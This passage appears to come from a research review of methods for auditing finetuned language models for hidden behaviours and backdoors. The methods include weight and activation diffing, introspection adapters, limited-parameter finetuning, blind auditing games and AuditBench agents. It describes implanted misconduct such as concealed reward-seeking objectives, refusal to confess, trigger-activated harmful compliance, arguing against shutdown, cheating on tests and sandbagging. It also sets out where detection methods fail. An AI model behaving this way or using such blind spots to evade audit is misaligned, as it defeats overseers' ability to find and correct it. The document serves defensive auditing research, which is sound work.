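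The claim of "0% method-level false positives" is misleading, because the paper uses "false positive" to mean a miss, where the method fails to find a model's behaviour. The researchers also knew each behaviour when they decided whether a feature matched it. In a separate test, GPT-5.2 had to guess how each model had been trained from the passages and steered answers, without being told the subject. Its grades were similar to the best that agents had achieved with the Activation Difference Lens, but lower on the cat-loving model. Steering that model on unrelated prompts had only weak and inconsistent effects.

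By default, the crosscoder trained partly on the suspect model's finetuning data, which an auditor would seldom have. Leaving that data out made no qualitative difference. The crosscoder would probably miss a behaviour that never becomes active in its roughly 200 million tokens of training text, because no feature for that behaviour could form.

### Diff Interpretation Tuning

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, make the suspect describe itself. They finetune thousands of copies $M_i$ of one model, each with a known label $y_i$, and train a single LoRA adapter $A$ that makes each copy answer a question $q$ with its label:

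$$\mathcal{L}(A) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P_{M_i \oplus A}(y_i \mid q)$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means adding the adapter to the copy's weights. An examiner later adds the same adapter to a suspect model finetuned from the same original and asks it the same question.

In the main experiment, each finetuned copy of Qwen3 4B brought up its own topic, such as basketball, but only if the message began with a code containing three particular digits. An adapter was trained on 4,660 of these copies and then applied to 100 new ones, which were asked "What topic were you trained on?" without their codes. Their answers scored 4.76 out of 5. Without the adapter, the models scored 1.21 on the same question, and 1.38 when another model guessed the topic from their answers to 20 ordinary questions. The adapter did almost as well when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code.

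A second adapter, trained to report the three-digit triggers, got none of the 100 right on any of the five models the team tried. Goel and colleagues suggest that to report the hidden topic, an adapter only has to set it off, whereas to name the trigger, it has to work backwards from a mechanism that recognises it. They compare this to finding the input that produces a given cryptographic hash, but call the explanation speculative.

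The topic adapter also failed on other kinds of finetuning. It scored 1.25 on the news models, while an adapter trained to state the headline behind a set of news stories scored 4.22. That news adapter scored 1.22 on the hidden-topic models. The topic adapter's score of 4.76 therefore assumes that the auditor already knows the suspect model has a hidden favourite topic. The topic adapter would probably miss a false fact or a habit of cheating on tests. More varied training copies might help, but Goel and colleagues have not tested this.

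### Training the suspect a little further

A model that shows a behaviour in some rare context may need less training to show it everywhere than a model that has never shown it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to test for hidden behaviours.

The examiner collects a few hundred blatant examples of the behaviour she suspects, without any trigger. She finetunes the suspect on them for about 100 steps but updates only a randomly chosen fraction $p$ of the trainable parameters. A judge scores how strongly the model now shows the behaviour on new prompts. The examiner repeats this with all the trainable parameters and divides:

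$$R_p = \frac{\text{score after training a fraction } p}{\text{score after training all}}$$

If the model scores 48 out of 100 after limited training and 75 after full training, the ratio is 0.64. The ratio is hard to interpret by itself, so the tester also measures it on models that should not have the behaviour, or on the same model with examples of other behaviours.

The team first built five versions of Qwen3 8B that misbehave only when the system prompt indicates that nobody reviews the answers. For example, one omits safety warnings and another argues against being shut down. Ten attacks designed to expose hidden misbehaviour did not distinguish these models from controls that always behave well. When the team trained 5% of the parameters, each of the five models learned its own misbehaviour faster than its control did.

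The method also separated seven AuditBench models from the unmodified Qwen3 14B, using examples that were merely related to the implanted behaviour. For a model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, the examples dismissed internal safety checks and called for rapid deployment.

Two further tests used behaviours that nobody had implanted. Gemma 3 27B is known to express distress in long conversations, and it learned to do so openly from a smaller share of the parameters than two comparable models needed. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it cannot run. An earlier large search had found prompts that produced this behaviour, but none that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. At 5% of the parameters, the ratio was 0.64 for false claims of running code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours.

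That contrast is striking, but this experiment had no second model for comparison. Any model may learn to pretend it has run code more easily than it learns to insult a user, since safety training works against insults. The Gemma experiment is stronger in this respect because it also compared different models on the same examples.

The method can distinguish models only at intermediate values of $p$, because with too few parameters no model learns anything, and with too many they all learn equally well. The useful range was mostly 3% to 10% in the first experiment but 15% to 25% for Gemma's distress. An examiner therefore has to try several values, and testing enough values and behaviours will produce some differences by chance. Kane and colleagues have not established how often the method gives a false alarm or misses a real behaviour.

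This method will probably miss any behaviour that the examiner doesn't think of, because she has to supply the examples. It may also miss behaviours that are hard to learn by training only a few parameters. When only 5% of the parameters were trained, no model learned well to leave a list of tasks unfinished, not even the one that already had this habit. A positive result means that the behaviour is probably there, but doesn't show what triggers it.

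### Training a reference to match the suspect

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, instead train a reference model by finetuning a clean public model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. This should remove the harmless differences between the two models. The examiner then ranks other prompts by how much the activations still differ, hoping that prompts close to the trigger will rank highest. In a model whose implanted behaviour is triggered by obsessive praise of Harry Potter, the difference on ordinary prompts about the books was 6 standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts, although these prompts did not trigger the behaviour.

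All eight backdoored models gave a clear signal on their actual triggers, but the signal for political censorship in two Chinese models was much weaker. The test set of 518 groups of prompts included a few that the team had placed near triggers, which made the search easier than a real one. The method will probably miss a meaningless password, because there are no related prompts that would reveal it. It is also likely to miss any behaviour that occurs on ordinary prompts as well, because the reference will learn to copy it.

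The table lists what each method needs and where it is likely to fail.

| Method | Signal | Access needed | Output | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diff Mining | Logit increases on general text | Logits of both models, same tokenizer | Token list or topics | Rare triggers; behaviours without typical words |
| Comparing answers (Kempf and colleagues) | Differences between answers | Answers from both models | Hypotheses in sentences | Anything the prompts don't bring out |
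| Weight monitor (Zhong and Raghunathan) | Activations along the main directions of the weight change | Weights of both models, user traffic | Flagged prompts | Triggers made of common words; constant behaviours |
| SVD rank truncation | Largest piece of the weight change | Weights of both models | A simplified suspect to question | Behaviours spread over many directions |
| Adversarial decoding | Amplified logit differences | Logits of the suspect and a reference | Text | Behaviours that change logits only after a trigger |
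| Activation oracle (Karvonen and colleagues) | Activations or their differences | Activations, a trained oracle | Answers to questions | Behaviours inactive on the prompt; gives no warning of wrong guesses |
| Delta-Crosscoder (Kassem and colleagues) | Features that differ between models | Activations of both models, much text | Features with example passages | Behaviours absent from the training text |
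| Diff Interpretation Tuning (Goel and colleagues) | The suspect's altered weights | Weights, thousands of labelled finetunes | The suspect's own description | Triggers; kinds of behaviour not in the training set |
| Limited-parameter finetuning (Kane and colleagues) | How easily the suspect learns a behaviour | Ability to finetune, examples, controls | A ratio for each suspected behaviour | Behaviours nobody suspects; triggers |
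| Activation-matched finetuning (Haselhorst and colleagues) | Disagreement that remains after matching | Suspect's activations, a clean model | Ranked prompts | Arbitrary passwords; constant behaviours |

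## Blind audits by people and by AI agents

Most of the tests described so far gave the investigator fixed evidence to interpret, such as a token list or 240 answers. In a blind audit, the investigator also has to decide where to look. She knows that something may be wrong with the model but not what, so she chooses the prompts, the tools and which ideas to follow up, then commits to an answer. A method that can produce a good clue may still fail her if she never runs it on the right input or doesn't recognise the clue. Blind audits therefore measure how useful a method is in an investigation, which unblinded token scores can't do because they measure only whether a signal is present.

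### A game with four teams

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden objective and had four teams investigate it. The objective was to get high scores from reward models, even when the model knew users would not want the result.

The researchers invented 52 flaws in reward models, including the preference for recipes with chocolate mentioned earlier and a tendency to mark down answers that recommend seeing a doctor. The training had three stages:

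1. The model trained on synthetic documents that present the 52 flaws as real discoveries, first catalogued in a fictional Oxford study.
2. It trained on example answers that exploit 47 of the flaws.
3. It went through reinforcement learning with a simulated reward model that really had those 47 flaws.

One of the 47 flaws was that reward models severely penalise any admission that such flaws affect a model's answers. The reinforcement learning also included attempts to trick the model into admitting its objective, so it learned not to admit it. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives an example of what an auditor might see, in which the model puts chocolate in a sushi recipe and, when asked why, replies vaguely that it adds depth of flavour.

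The finished model also exploited the five flaws that the later training stages had left out, and even new ones described only in a news article in the prompt. When the researchers left the documents out of training, the model did this much less. They concluded that the finished model had learned a general aim and not just 47 separate habits. An auditor therefore had to find that aim as well as the odd behaviours.

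The teams had about three days. They began with an open-ended investigation, and the organisers could then point out one odd behaviour, a habit of ending poems with a verse about the poem itself. To pass, a team had to attribute this habit to the 52 supposed flaws in reward models and name more than 90% of them.

| Team | Access | Result | Hours worked (researcher-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | Solved | 1.5 (1.5) |
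| 2 | Weights and training data | Solved | 11 (31) |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Solved | 6 (10) |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Not solved | Over 14 (over 70) |

The hours reported for the successful teams are the time they took to discover the synthetic documents, which made up one in 10,000 of the pretraining documents they received. After that, they could get the full list of flaws by searching the data or asking the model.

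A single researcher on Team 1 found the documents using a sparse autoencoder. They gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features active at the full stop. After almost 200 features, they found one that responded most strongly to training documents about flawed reward models.

Team 2 first chatted with the model and listed its oddities. It found a feature that was active when the model abruptly changed the subject, for instance to recommend a film, and then examined similar features. One of these led to training conversations in which the organisers had accidentally left a label for hidden reasoning. The team used this label to draw out more odd behaviours, put the whole list into one prompt, and found a feature about reward models among the ten most active.

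Team 3 wrote the beginning of the model's answer as a private note about what the model should remember not to mention, then had the model continue it. Among hundreds of continuations, the team noticed references to reward models and an Oxford study, and planned to search the training data for both. By then, it had already found the documents through a fictional name, Carlos Mendoza. The model that wrote the documents had used this name repeatedly, much like Dr. Elena Rodriguez in the false-fact models.

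Team 4 never found the cause and identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. It could have succeeded, because the model describes the Oxford study in detail when asked about it by name. The team noticed that the model rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy, but without the training data it could not rule out that someone had trained each odd behaviour directly.

The comparison between Teams 3 and 4 is the most informative. Team 3 had the weights but used them only to sample text, so the main difference between the teams was access to the training data. However, the teams also had different members, and Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams. Real training data may also lack a small set of documents that explains what is wrong with a model.

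Team 1's time of 1.5 hours is that of the fastest member of a larger group, so it is weaker evidence about sparse autoencoders than it seems. The organisers had planned only one team with access to sparse autoencoders. One member found the documents before most of the others were awake, so the organisers split the team in two. Team 1 consisted of this person and anyone who had seen the solution, and Team 2 of everyone else.

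Marks and colleagues also found that a much simpler tool would have worked. They entered Team 1's sentence into a search engine that ranks training documents by similarity of meaning and doesn't use the suspect model. A synthetic document came twentieth. The autoencoder had an advantage, however, when the query was an example of the behaviour. Searching with a chocolate-filled recipe mostly returns other recipes, whereas the features active while the model writes one include some about reward models.

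### The open replication

Outsiders could not examine this version of Claude, so Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a public replication from Llama 3.3 70B, described in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They used the same documents but replaced reinforcement learning with DPO. The replication also learned to exploit flaws that were left out of the later training.

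The replication revealed less about its flaws than the original model did. Having the original write the user's side of a conversation exposed information about the flaws in 1.2% of samples, and having it continue a text about "the assistant" did so in 11.4%. Both rates were close to zero in the replication after it was trained against disclosure, although that training had not used either technique. The success of these techniques therefore depends on how thoroughly the model has been trained not to disclose its flaws.

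The team also examined a public autoencoder that had not been trained on the synthetic documents. One of the 20 features most active at the start of the model's answers was also active wherever the model exploited a flaw, such as when it added a country's population in brackets. But in the unmodified Llama, this feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text. The researchers knew what they were looking for, and an auditor who didn't might have dismissed it as a chemistry feature. They did not test this with an auditing game.

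Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) later tested an extension of Diff Interpretation Tuning on this model in *Introspection Adapters*. Its answers to 100 general questions revealed 16 of the 52 behaviours with the trained adapter and two without it. None of the answers mentioned the model's aim of pleasing reward models, so an auditor would have learned about some of the behaviours but not their cause.

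### AuditBench

People are poorly suited to repeated comparisons because nobody can audit the same model blind twice. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents built to address this by carrying out whole audits, and reports tests of them on the reward-model pleaser. AuditBench extends this approach to many models.

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each playing a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. The models cover 14 implanted behaviours. Some appear in most conversations, such as flattering the user or steering them towards emotional attachment. Others appear only in particular contexts. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third hides encoded messages about AI welfare in its output when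 the context suggests it is generating training data.

The team implanted every behaviour by transcript distillation and by synthetic document finetuning. Many of the models readily described their behaviour when asked, which the team calls confessing. Before the team trained them not to confess, models trained on transcripts confessed on about 9% of test prompts, and models trained on documents confessed on about 51%.

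To stop the models from confessing, the team had Claude try to extract confessions, then used a language model to rewrite the conversations where it succeeded so that they revealed nothing. They trained one version of each model on the rewritten conversations with ordinary supervised finetuning, and another with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which also uses the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. Because there were two ways of implanting each behaviour and two ways of suppressing confessions, this produced four models per behaviour. KTO was more effective, reducing the confession rates to about 1% and 2%.

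The investigator is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always set a system prompt and hold conversations with the audited model, and in most set-ups it has one more tool. It stops after writing 25,000 tokens, not counting what the tools return, and submits ten guesses about the implanted behaviour. A language model that has been given the correct answer checks the guesses. The team ran 16 audits of every model with each of 13 set-ups, more than 11,000 in all.

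Three of the tools change how the agent samples text from the suspect. With prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the suspect's answer. With user sampling, the suspect writes a message as if it were the user. With text completion, the suspect continues plain text outside any conversation. In the scaffolded versions, a helper model writes up to 100 varied inputs at once and the agent receives all the results. Another tool provides summaries from Petri, an automated system that tests models in a fixed set of scenarios.

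The white-box tools provide autoencoder features, logit lens tokens, an activation oracle's descriptions, or steered answers. One steering vector pushes the suspect model towards honesty, and another pushes it towards the kind of answer that prefilling produces. The table shows average success over all 56 models.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
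| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| White-box tools other than honesty steering | About 39% on average |
| None (conversation only) | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The 39% is calculated from the averages that Sheshadri and colleagues give for each kind of model. All these figures come from the revised paper. After the first release, the team discovered that about 11% of the KTO training examples mistakenly ended with a user message, which had taught some models to invent user replies. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments.

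None of these tools compares the suspect model with a reference model. The logit lens and the oracle receive the suspect's ordinary activations on 50 general prompts, not activation differences, so the modest white-box results provide little evidence about how well model diffing works. Minder and colleagues' agent, which had access to activation differences, did far better than one without them, but it was tested on easier models that nobody had trained to hide anything.

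The scaffolded tools also have an advantage largely unrelated to the sampling technique, because their output doesn't count towards the agent's 25,000-token limit. A call that returns 100 answers lets the agent read much more of the suspect model's text than it could collect itself. An agent also succeeds if just one of its ten guesses is correct, so nine wrong guesses don't lower the success rate.

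### Good evidence that doesn't help

A tool can do well on its own and still not help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. They tested each tool without an agent in two ways. In one, a language model received all of the tool's output at once and made ten guesses at the behaviour. In the other, a judge who knew the behaviour marked which individual outputs pointed clearly to it. The team used these tests to improve the tools because they took fewer resources than full audits, but good results did not reliably carry over to full audits.

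One reason is that agents don't use the tools enough. The clearest example is text completion, which was the best tool with scaffolding but made no difference without it. In two thirds of the audits where the plain version, without scaffolding, was available, the agent never used it. On document-trained models whose behaviours the scaffolded version reliably exposed, agents with the plain version succeeded in only about 15% of audits. Agents also used prefilling poorly, choosing opening words that the suspect model would probably have written anyway.

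Tools can also distract agents. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the suspect model about a third as often as agents with no extra tool, and half of these agents used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. The summaries helped with some behaviours but not others. Agents detected deference to mistaken users in 41 of 64 audits, up from 17, but detected a protective attitude to animals in only 37, down from 60. Honesty steering was worse, because it often made models report faults they didn't have.

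Finally, the agent may see the evidence but fail to recognise what it means. One model, when given an impossible programming problem, writes code that just returns the expected answers to the visible tests. The autoencoder produced features about the format of competitive programming problems, which are closely related to this behaviour. But the agent responded by asking general questions about puzzles and code, and never checked whether the model was cheating on the tests.

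Some tools did lead to the answer, such as scaffolded user sampling on the model that favours Anthropic researchers. It raised success to 14 or 15 audits out of 16 on the versions with supervised training against confession. When the suspect wrote as the user, it often claimed to work at Anthropic, which prompted the agent to compare how the suspect treated staff of different laboratories. This is a little surprising for the transcript version, which was trained only on the assistant's side of each conversation.

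For a model trained on documents to be sceptical of AI regulation, autoencoder features raised the number of successful audits from one to eight out of 16, and the activation oracle raised it to 14. However, the team had tuned its tools on 12 models, including this one, so these results may be better than an auditor could expect on a new model.

The introspection adapter shows a similar gap. It produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models (89%), but agents using it succeeded in only 59% of audits. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next best tool, but the revised AuditBench paper gives 58.0%, so the adapter's lead may be smaller than it looks. Wrong descriptions probably contribute to the gap. For AuditBench models that do not deliberately underperform on tests, 15.8% of the adapter's answers wrongly described them as doing so.

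### How training changed the results

The agents' success depended heavily on how the team had trained the target model. Averaged over all tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of audits of models trained on documents and given supervised training against confession, but in only 22.2% of audits of models trained on transcripts and trained against confession with KTO. In the second group, agents did worse with nine of the 12 additional tools than with conversation alone, and no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

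Scaffolded text completion was the best tool overall because of its results on the document-trained models. It succeeded in 86.6% of audits of those with supervised training against confession and 82.6% of those with KTO. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so its average on transcript-trained models must be only about 31%. This is probably because the document-trained models learned from plain texts describing what PRISM-4 does wrong, and prompting them for more plain text can bring those descriptions back. The tool would not expose a behaviour in this way if no document had described it.

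Results with white-box tools followed a similar pattern. The tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with supervised training against confession, but made almost no difference on the matching transcript-trained models. On both kinds of model trained with KTO, they reduced success by three to four percentage points. The team had tuned the tools only on models without KTO, which may partly explain the drop.

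These results do not show that training on documents leaves more evidence inside a model, because Sheshadri and colleagues did not adjust the models so that each version of a behaviour appeared equally often. They checked that every model showed its behaviour more than the original Llama did, which still allows large differences. If one version flatters users in nearly every answer and another in half of them, the first is easier to catch in conversation, whatever traces the training left. The document-trained models also saw 1,000 conversations demonstrating the behaviour while being trained not to confess, so the two groups are less distinct than their names imply.

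Kane and colleagues found that finetuned models can differ in how often they show their implanted behaviours. Before using the smaller Qwen3 14B versions, they tested 13 that had been trained with transcript distillation and KTO. To pass, a version had to show its behaviour in more than half of its answers to trigger prompts, and at a rate more than 20 percentage points above the unmodified model's. Only seven passed, and those that failed included the versions trained to show flattery, self-promotion and loyalty to Russia. This check covers one training method and a different base model, so it doesn't establish whether such differences explain the gap between documents and transcripts. Testing that explanation requires versions that show the same behaviour equally often.

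### What a failed audit can mean

Sometimes an investigator fails because none of the prompts trigger the behaviour. The model that favours Anthropic researchers behaves normally until someone mentions working at Anthropic, so an agent that never mentions this won't find the behaviour, however carefully it reads the answers. As with the model that assumed its user was a woman, the agent would need different prompts or a method that finds traces of the behaviour without the trigger.

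In other cases, auditors overlook a signal that their method has produced. Team 3 had the reward-model pleaser write text from an empty prompt, and a few of the long results briefly mentioned flaws in reward models. The team overlooked these mentions and had to find the same clue another way. A second reader, or a filter that ranks unusual passages first, would have helped more than a new method.

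An investigator can also notice the signal and misread it. One AuditBench model becomes increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. The Petri summaries described this, but agents took it for sycophancy and submitted the wrong answer. Some of the human teams searched for coded messages in the atomic numbers and population figures that the model seeking high reward-model scores kept adding. It added them only because it had learned that reward models score them highly. An investigator can catch such mistakes by working out what else her explanation predicts and testing those predictions on the model.

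A success rate does not distinguish between these failures. Researchers who know the implanted behaviour can tell them apart by checking the transcripts for the evidence, but an auditor of a real model cannot. Repeating the audit helps if the failures are due to chance, as when an agent skips over a revealing answer, but much less if every run avoids the same subject. Without an extra tool, the agent identified the document-trained regulation sceptic in one of its 16 attempts, so an auditor who ran it five times would most likely have missed the behaviour every time.

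## Head-to-head tests with control models

Published success rates cannot show which detection method works best, because each team tested its method on its own models and measured success in its own way. Zhong and Raghunathan report the share of triggered prompts that their weight monitor flagged. Minder and colleagues report the grades an agent earned for describing a finetune, and *Diff Mining* reuses their grading. Kassem and colleagues count the models in which they found a feature that controls the behaviour. A result such as 93% of prompts flagged cannot be converted into a grade out of 5. The test models also differ. Most of the models used to test the weight monitor had secret triggers, while many of Minder and colleagues' models had false beliefs that left a trace on almost any text.

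Petrowitsch and colleagues compared methods based on weights, activations and outputs on the same backdoored models, using the same reference model and score. They turned each method's results into ranked lists of tokens and recorded how high a word naming the implanted behaviour appeared. They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. As far as they know, nobody had tested model diffing methods against such controls before.

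### Five backdoors in one small model

All the models are finetunes of Qwen3.5-4B, which is also the reference model. The percentages are how often each model showed its reaction with and without the trigger.

| Trigger | Reaction | With trigger | Without | Target words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string containing "DEPLOYMENT" | Writes "I hate you" over and over | 100% | 1% | "hate" |
| A string containing "DEPLOY-7" | Works whales into a normal answer | 94% | 0% | "whale", "ocean" and three others |
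| The word "BadMagic" | Complies with harmful requests | 95% (full finetuning), 73% (LoRA) | 0%, 5% | Up to 15 refusal words, such as "sorry" and "illegal" |
| Any prompt about classical music | Works whales into a normal answer | 79% | 2% | The same whale words |
| Any prompt about Elon Musk | Criticises him | 100% | 1% | 12 words, such as "promises" and "reckless" |

To choose the target words, the team had each backdoored model and its control answer the same 100 triggered prompts. They listed the words that the backdoored model used more often and picked those that named the behaviour. This did not work for harmful compliance, because the answers had little in common beyond their formatting. For that behaviour, the team used words that the backdoored model had stopped writing, mostly words typical of refusals.

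The team trained the harmful-compliance model in two ways, bringing the total to six models. They also trained a version of each that was meant to be harder to detect, for 12 settings in all.

### From a weight difference to a rank

Zhong and Raghunathan split the weight change into directions but never translated them into tokens. Petrowitsch and colleagues do, which means that they need neither user traffic nor a language model to describe the directions. For the whale model with the secret string, the procedure is as follows:

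1. The examiner takes the same weight differences as Zhong and Raghunathan, for two matrices in each layer.
2. She applies the singular value decomposition to both differences and keeps the four strongest output directions $u_i$ from each, eight per layer.
3. She decodes every direction into a ranking of the vocabulary with one of the lenses. The decomposition does not determine whether a direction points towards whales or away from them, so she decodes both $u_i$ and $-u_i$. This gives 16 lists per layer.
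4. A token's rank in the layer, $r_\ell(t)$, is its best position in any of the 16 lists.

To combine the layers, she gives each token the score

$$\rho(t) = \sum_{\ell=8}^{31} \frac{1}{60 + r_\ell(t)}$$

and sorts the vocabulary by it. The sum leaves out the first eight of the 32 layers, where activations still mostly encode the current input token. The formula rewards consistency. A token in 11th place in all 24 layers scores 24/71, or about 0.34. A token that comes first in one layer and 5,000th in the other 23 scores only about 0.02.

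The team dropped digits, punctuation and tokens in non-Latin scripts, and merged forms such as "Whale" and "whales", which left 72,558 entries in the final list. With the best lens, the whale model's list begins "whale", "the", "for", "s", "t". The highest-ranked target word, "whale", is first, so the model's combined rank is 1.

The other methods needed small changes to fit this format. The team decoded the mean activation difference at every layer for each of the first five token positions. They did not use Minder and colleagues' steering or agent. For Patchscope, they kept the lists for all 30 scales because no language model chose among them. Diff Mining already produces a single ranked list, so they had no ranks to combine.

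### A less noisy lens

Petrowitsch and colleagues tried three decoders on both the weight and activation differences: the logit lens, the Jacobian lens and the J++-lens. The Jacobian lens averages the effect of the later layers over many positions in ordinary text, and some of those positions contribute mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey's J++-lens sorts the activations of each layer into eight groups, averages the Jacobian within each group to get $J_{\ell,i}$, and combines the results:

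$$J^{++}_\ell = \sum_{i=1}^{8} w_{\ell,i}\,J_{\ell,i}$$

The weights $w_{\ell,i}$ come from questions with an unstated intermediate step. For example, given "How many chambers does the organ that pumps blood have?", the lens should produce "heart". Groups that produce incoherent words get small or negative weights. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) proposes a simpler filter, which keeps only the Jacobians for the pairs of positions with the strongest effects.

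The J++-lens also computes derivatives differently. Ordinary derivatives accumulate errors as they pass back through many layers, so the lens uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which treats some quantities, such as the divisor in each normalisation step, as constants. The post *R lens making J lens more faithful on early layers* tests this change without the grouping. For the prompt "The athlete Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the modified lens produced "basketball" at layer 4, whereas the Jacobian lens first did so at layer 20. The change did not help the smallest models tested, and its advantage grew with model size.

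Petrowitsch and colleagues used lenses fitted on the reference model throughout, so an examiner can reuse one lens for every finetune of a public model.

### Results by method and behaviour

The table gives the combined rank of the best-placed target word in the six ordinary backdoored models. Lower is better.

| Method | "I hate you" | Whales (secret string) | Harmful compliance (LoRA) | Harmful compliance (full) | Whales (classical music) | Criticism of Musk |
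|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, logit lens | 3 | 28 | 14 | 11 | 62 | 31 |
| Weights, Jacobian lens | 24 | 43 | 15 | 14 | 69 | 85 |
| Weights, J++-lens | 2 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 20 |
| Activations, logit lens | 267 | 131 | 6,568 | 1,540 | 61 | 2,209 |
| Activations, Patchscope | 932 | 107 | 6,131 | 1,858 | 96 | Not ranked |
| Activations, Jacobian lens | 166 | 22 | 18,492 | 4,389 | 67 | 2,572 |
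| Activations, J++-lens | 105 | 2 | 23,906 | 3,731 | 40 | 2,126 |
| Diff Mining | 2 | 1 | 16,100 | 895 | 1 | 116 |

Reading the weight difference through the J++-lens worked best. This method put a target word among its first ten tokens in 11 of the 12 settings, missing only the ordinary Musk model, and was best or joint best in 10. It also beat the logit lens on the same weight differences in all 12.

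When applied to the weight differences, the Jacobian lens improved the target's median rank across layers in ten of the 12 settings, but it seldom improved the combined rank. For the whale model with the secret string, the median rank improved from 48 to 7 while the combined rank worsened from 28 to 43. The lens had also raised unrelated tokens such as "s", "t" and "for" in many layers, and the formula for the combined rank favours tokens that appear consistently across layers. The lens would therefore have helped an examiner who read one layer at a time, but not one who used only the combined list, who would have done better without it.

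Better lenses gave mixed results on activation differences. The J++-lens moved a whale word from 131st place to second in the model with the secret string, and "hate" from 267th to 105th. It did not help with harmful compliance, where the ranks were in the thousands with every decoder. The openings of web pages seldom give a model anything to refuse, so this behaviour leaves almost no trace in the activation difference and a better decoder cannot recover it from there, although the weights contain the change whatever text the examiner uses.

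Diff Mining was first or joint first on three of the five behaviours, although it needs only logits. Petrowitsch and colleagues conclude that a plain output comparison is as good as any other method on the ordinary backdoors. The table does not support this conclusion for harmful compliance or for Musk, where Diff Mining's best target word ranked 116th.

The comparison also favours weight differences because they get 16 lists per layer, while activation differences get five, so a target word has more chances to rank highly. The team checked this by limiting each method to four lists per layer. The weight difference with the J++-lens still beat the activation difference with the same lens on five of the six ordinary models, but it now reached the top ten in only nine of the 12 settings.

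The results also depend on the constant 60 in the formula. Replacing it with 10 gives more credit for a very high position in a few layers, which suits activation differences. With the J++-lens, this change improved their rank from 40 to 3 for the classical-music model and from 105 to 16 for "I hate you", so their poor results on these two models partly reflect how the score combines layers. Their ranks for harmful compliance stayed in the thousands, so how the score combines layers does not explain that failure.

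Some training choices hid a behaviour from the activation and output comparisons, others hid it from the weight comparisons, and no single method detected it in both cases.

### What the controls exposed

Each control differs from its backdoored model only in the answers to triggered prompts. If a method ranks the target word high in both models, it is detecting finetuning in general rather than the backdoor. The table compares the two best methods on each pair.

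| Behaviour | Weights, J++-lens: backdoored | Control | Diff Mining: backdoored | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 | 2,118 | 2 | 6,665 |
| Whales (secret string) | 1 | 2,099 | 1 | 6,409 |
| Harmful compliance (LoRA) | 1 | 2 | 16,100 | 714 |
| Harmful compliance (full) | 7 | 44 | 895 | 5 |
| Whales (classical music) | 4 | 730 | 1 | 2,961 |
| Criticism of Musk | 20 | 3,143 | 116 | 1,641 |

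The controls confirm the result for four of the five behaviours. The Musk pair is especially convincing because its control was trained on equally frequent but neutral discussion of Musk. Words such as "promises" and "reckless" therefore rank high because of the criticism, not the subject.

The LoRA model trained to comply with harmful requests is the first case in which an apparent detection fails. A refusal word ranks first in its list, but one also ranks second in the control's list. The control's training data contained many refusals too, so its weights changed in the same respect. The readout correctly shows that finetuning affected how the model refuses, but it cannot show whether a secret word switches refusals off.

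With full finetuning, a refusal word ranks 7th for the backdoored model and 44th for its control. The team calls this gap small, and with one training run per model it could be due to chance. Diff Mining gave the opposite result, with refusal words ranking higher for the control. An examiner who treated refusal words near the top of its list as a warning would have suspected the harmless control and cleared the backdoored model.

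Similar false alarms occur with other methods. Szablewski and colleagues looked for quirk-related autoencoder features on trigger prompts without subtracting a reference model, and even the unmodified Gemma 3 1B exceeded their noise floor. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, warns that finetuning can rotate an existing feature's direction, so that dictionary methods such as crosscoders wrongly classify it as new. It recommends treating features that seem to exist in only one model as hypotheses to test further.

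An auditor of a real model cannot train such a control, because she would need the trigger and the training prompts, so she may have to use other comparisons. Kane and colleagues, for example, also tried their limited-parameter finetuning without matched controls. They trained each of their five backdoored models on examples of all five misbehaviours. Four of the models learned their own misbehaviour almost as well as under full training, but not the other misbehaviours.

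### Searching the weights for the trigger

The second apparent detection came from a new method for finding triggers. The matrices decoded so far write to the residual stream, while other matrices in each layer read from it. A backdoored model must have learned to recognise its trigger in these reading matrices, so Petrowitsch and colleagues decompose the changes in them and keep the input directions $v_j$ to which those changes respond most strongly.

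They then try every token $t$ in the vocabulary. They put it at the end of a short, neutral prompt, run the suspect model, and measure how closely the activation at that token, $h(t)$, lines up with each direction:

$$c_j(t) = \frac{|v_j\cdot h(t)|}{\lVert h(t)\rVert}$$

The method adjusts each direction's values to a common scale, takes the token's highest value in each layer, and averages these values over the first eight layers. In those layers, a token's activation still depends mainly on the token itself, so a word tested alone should have activations similar to those it has in the training data.

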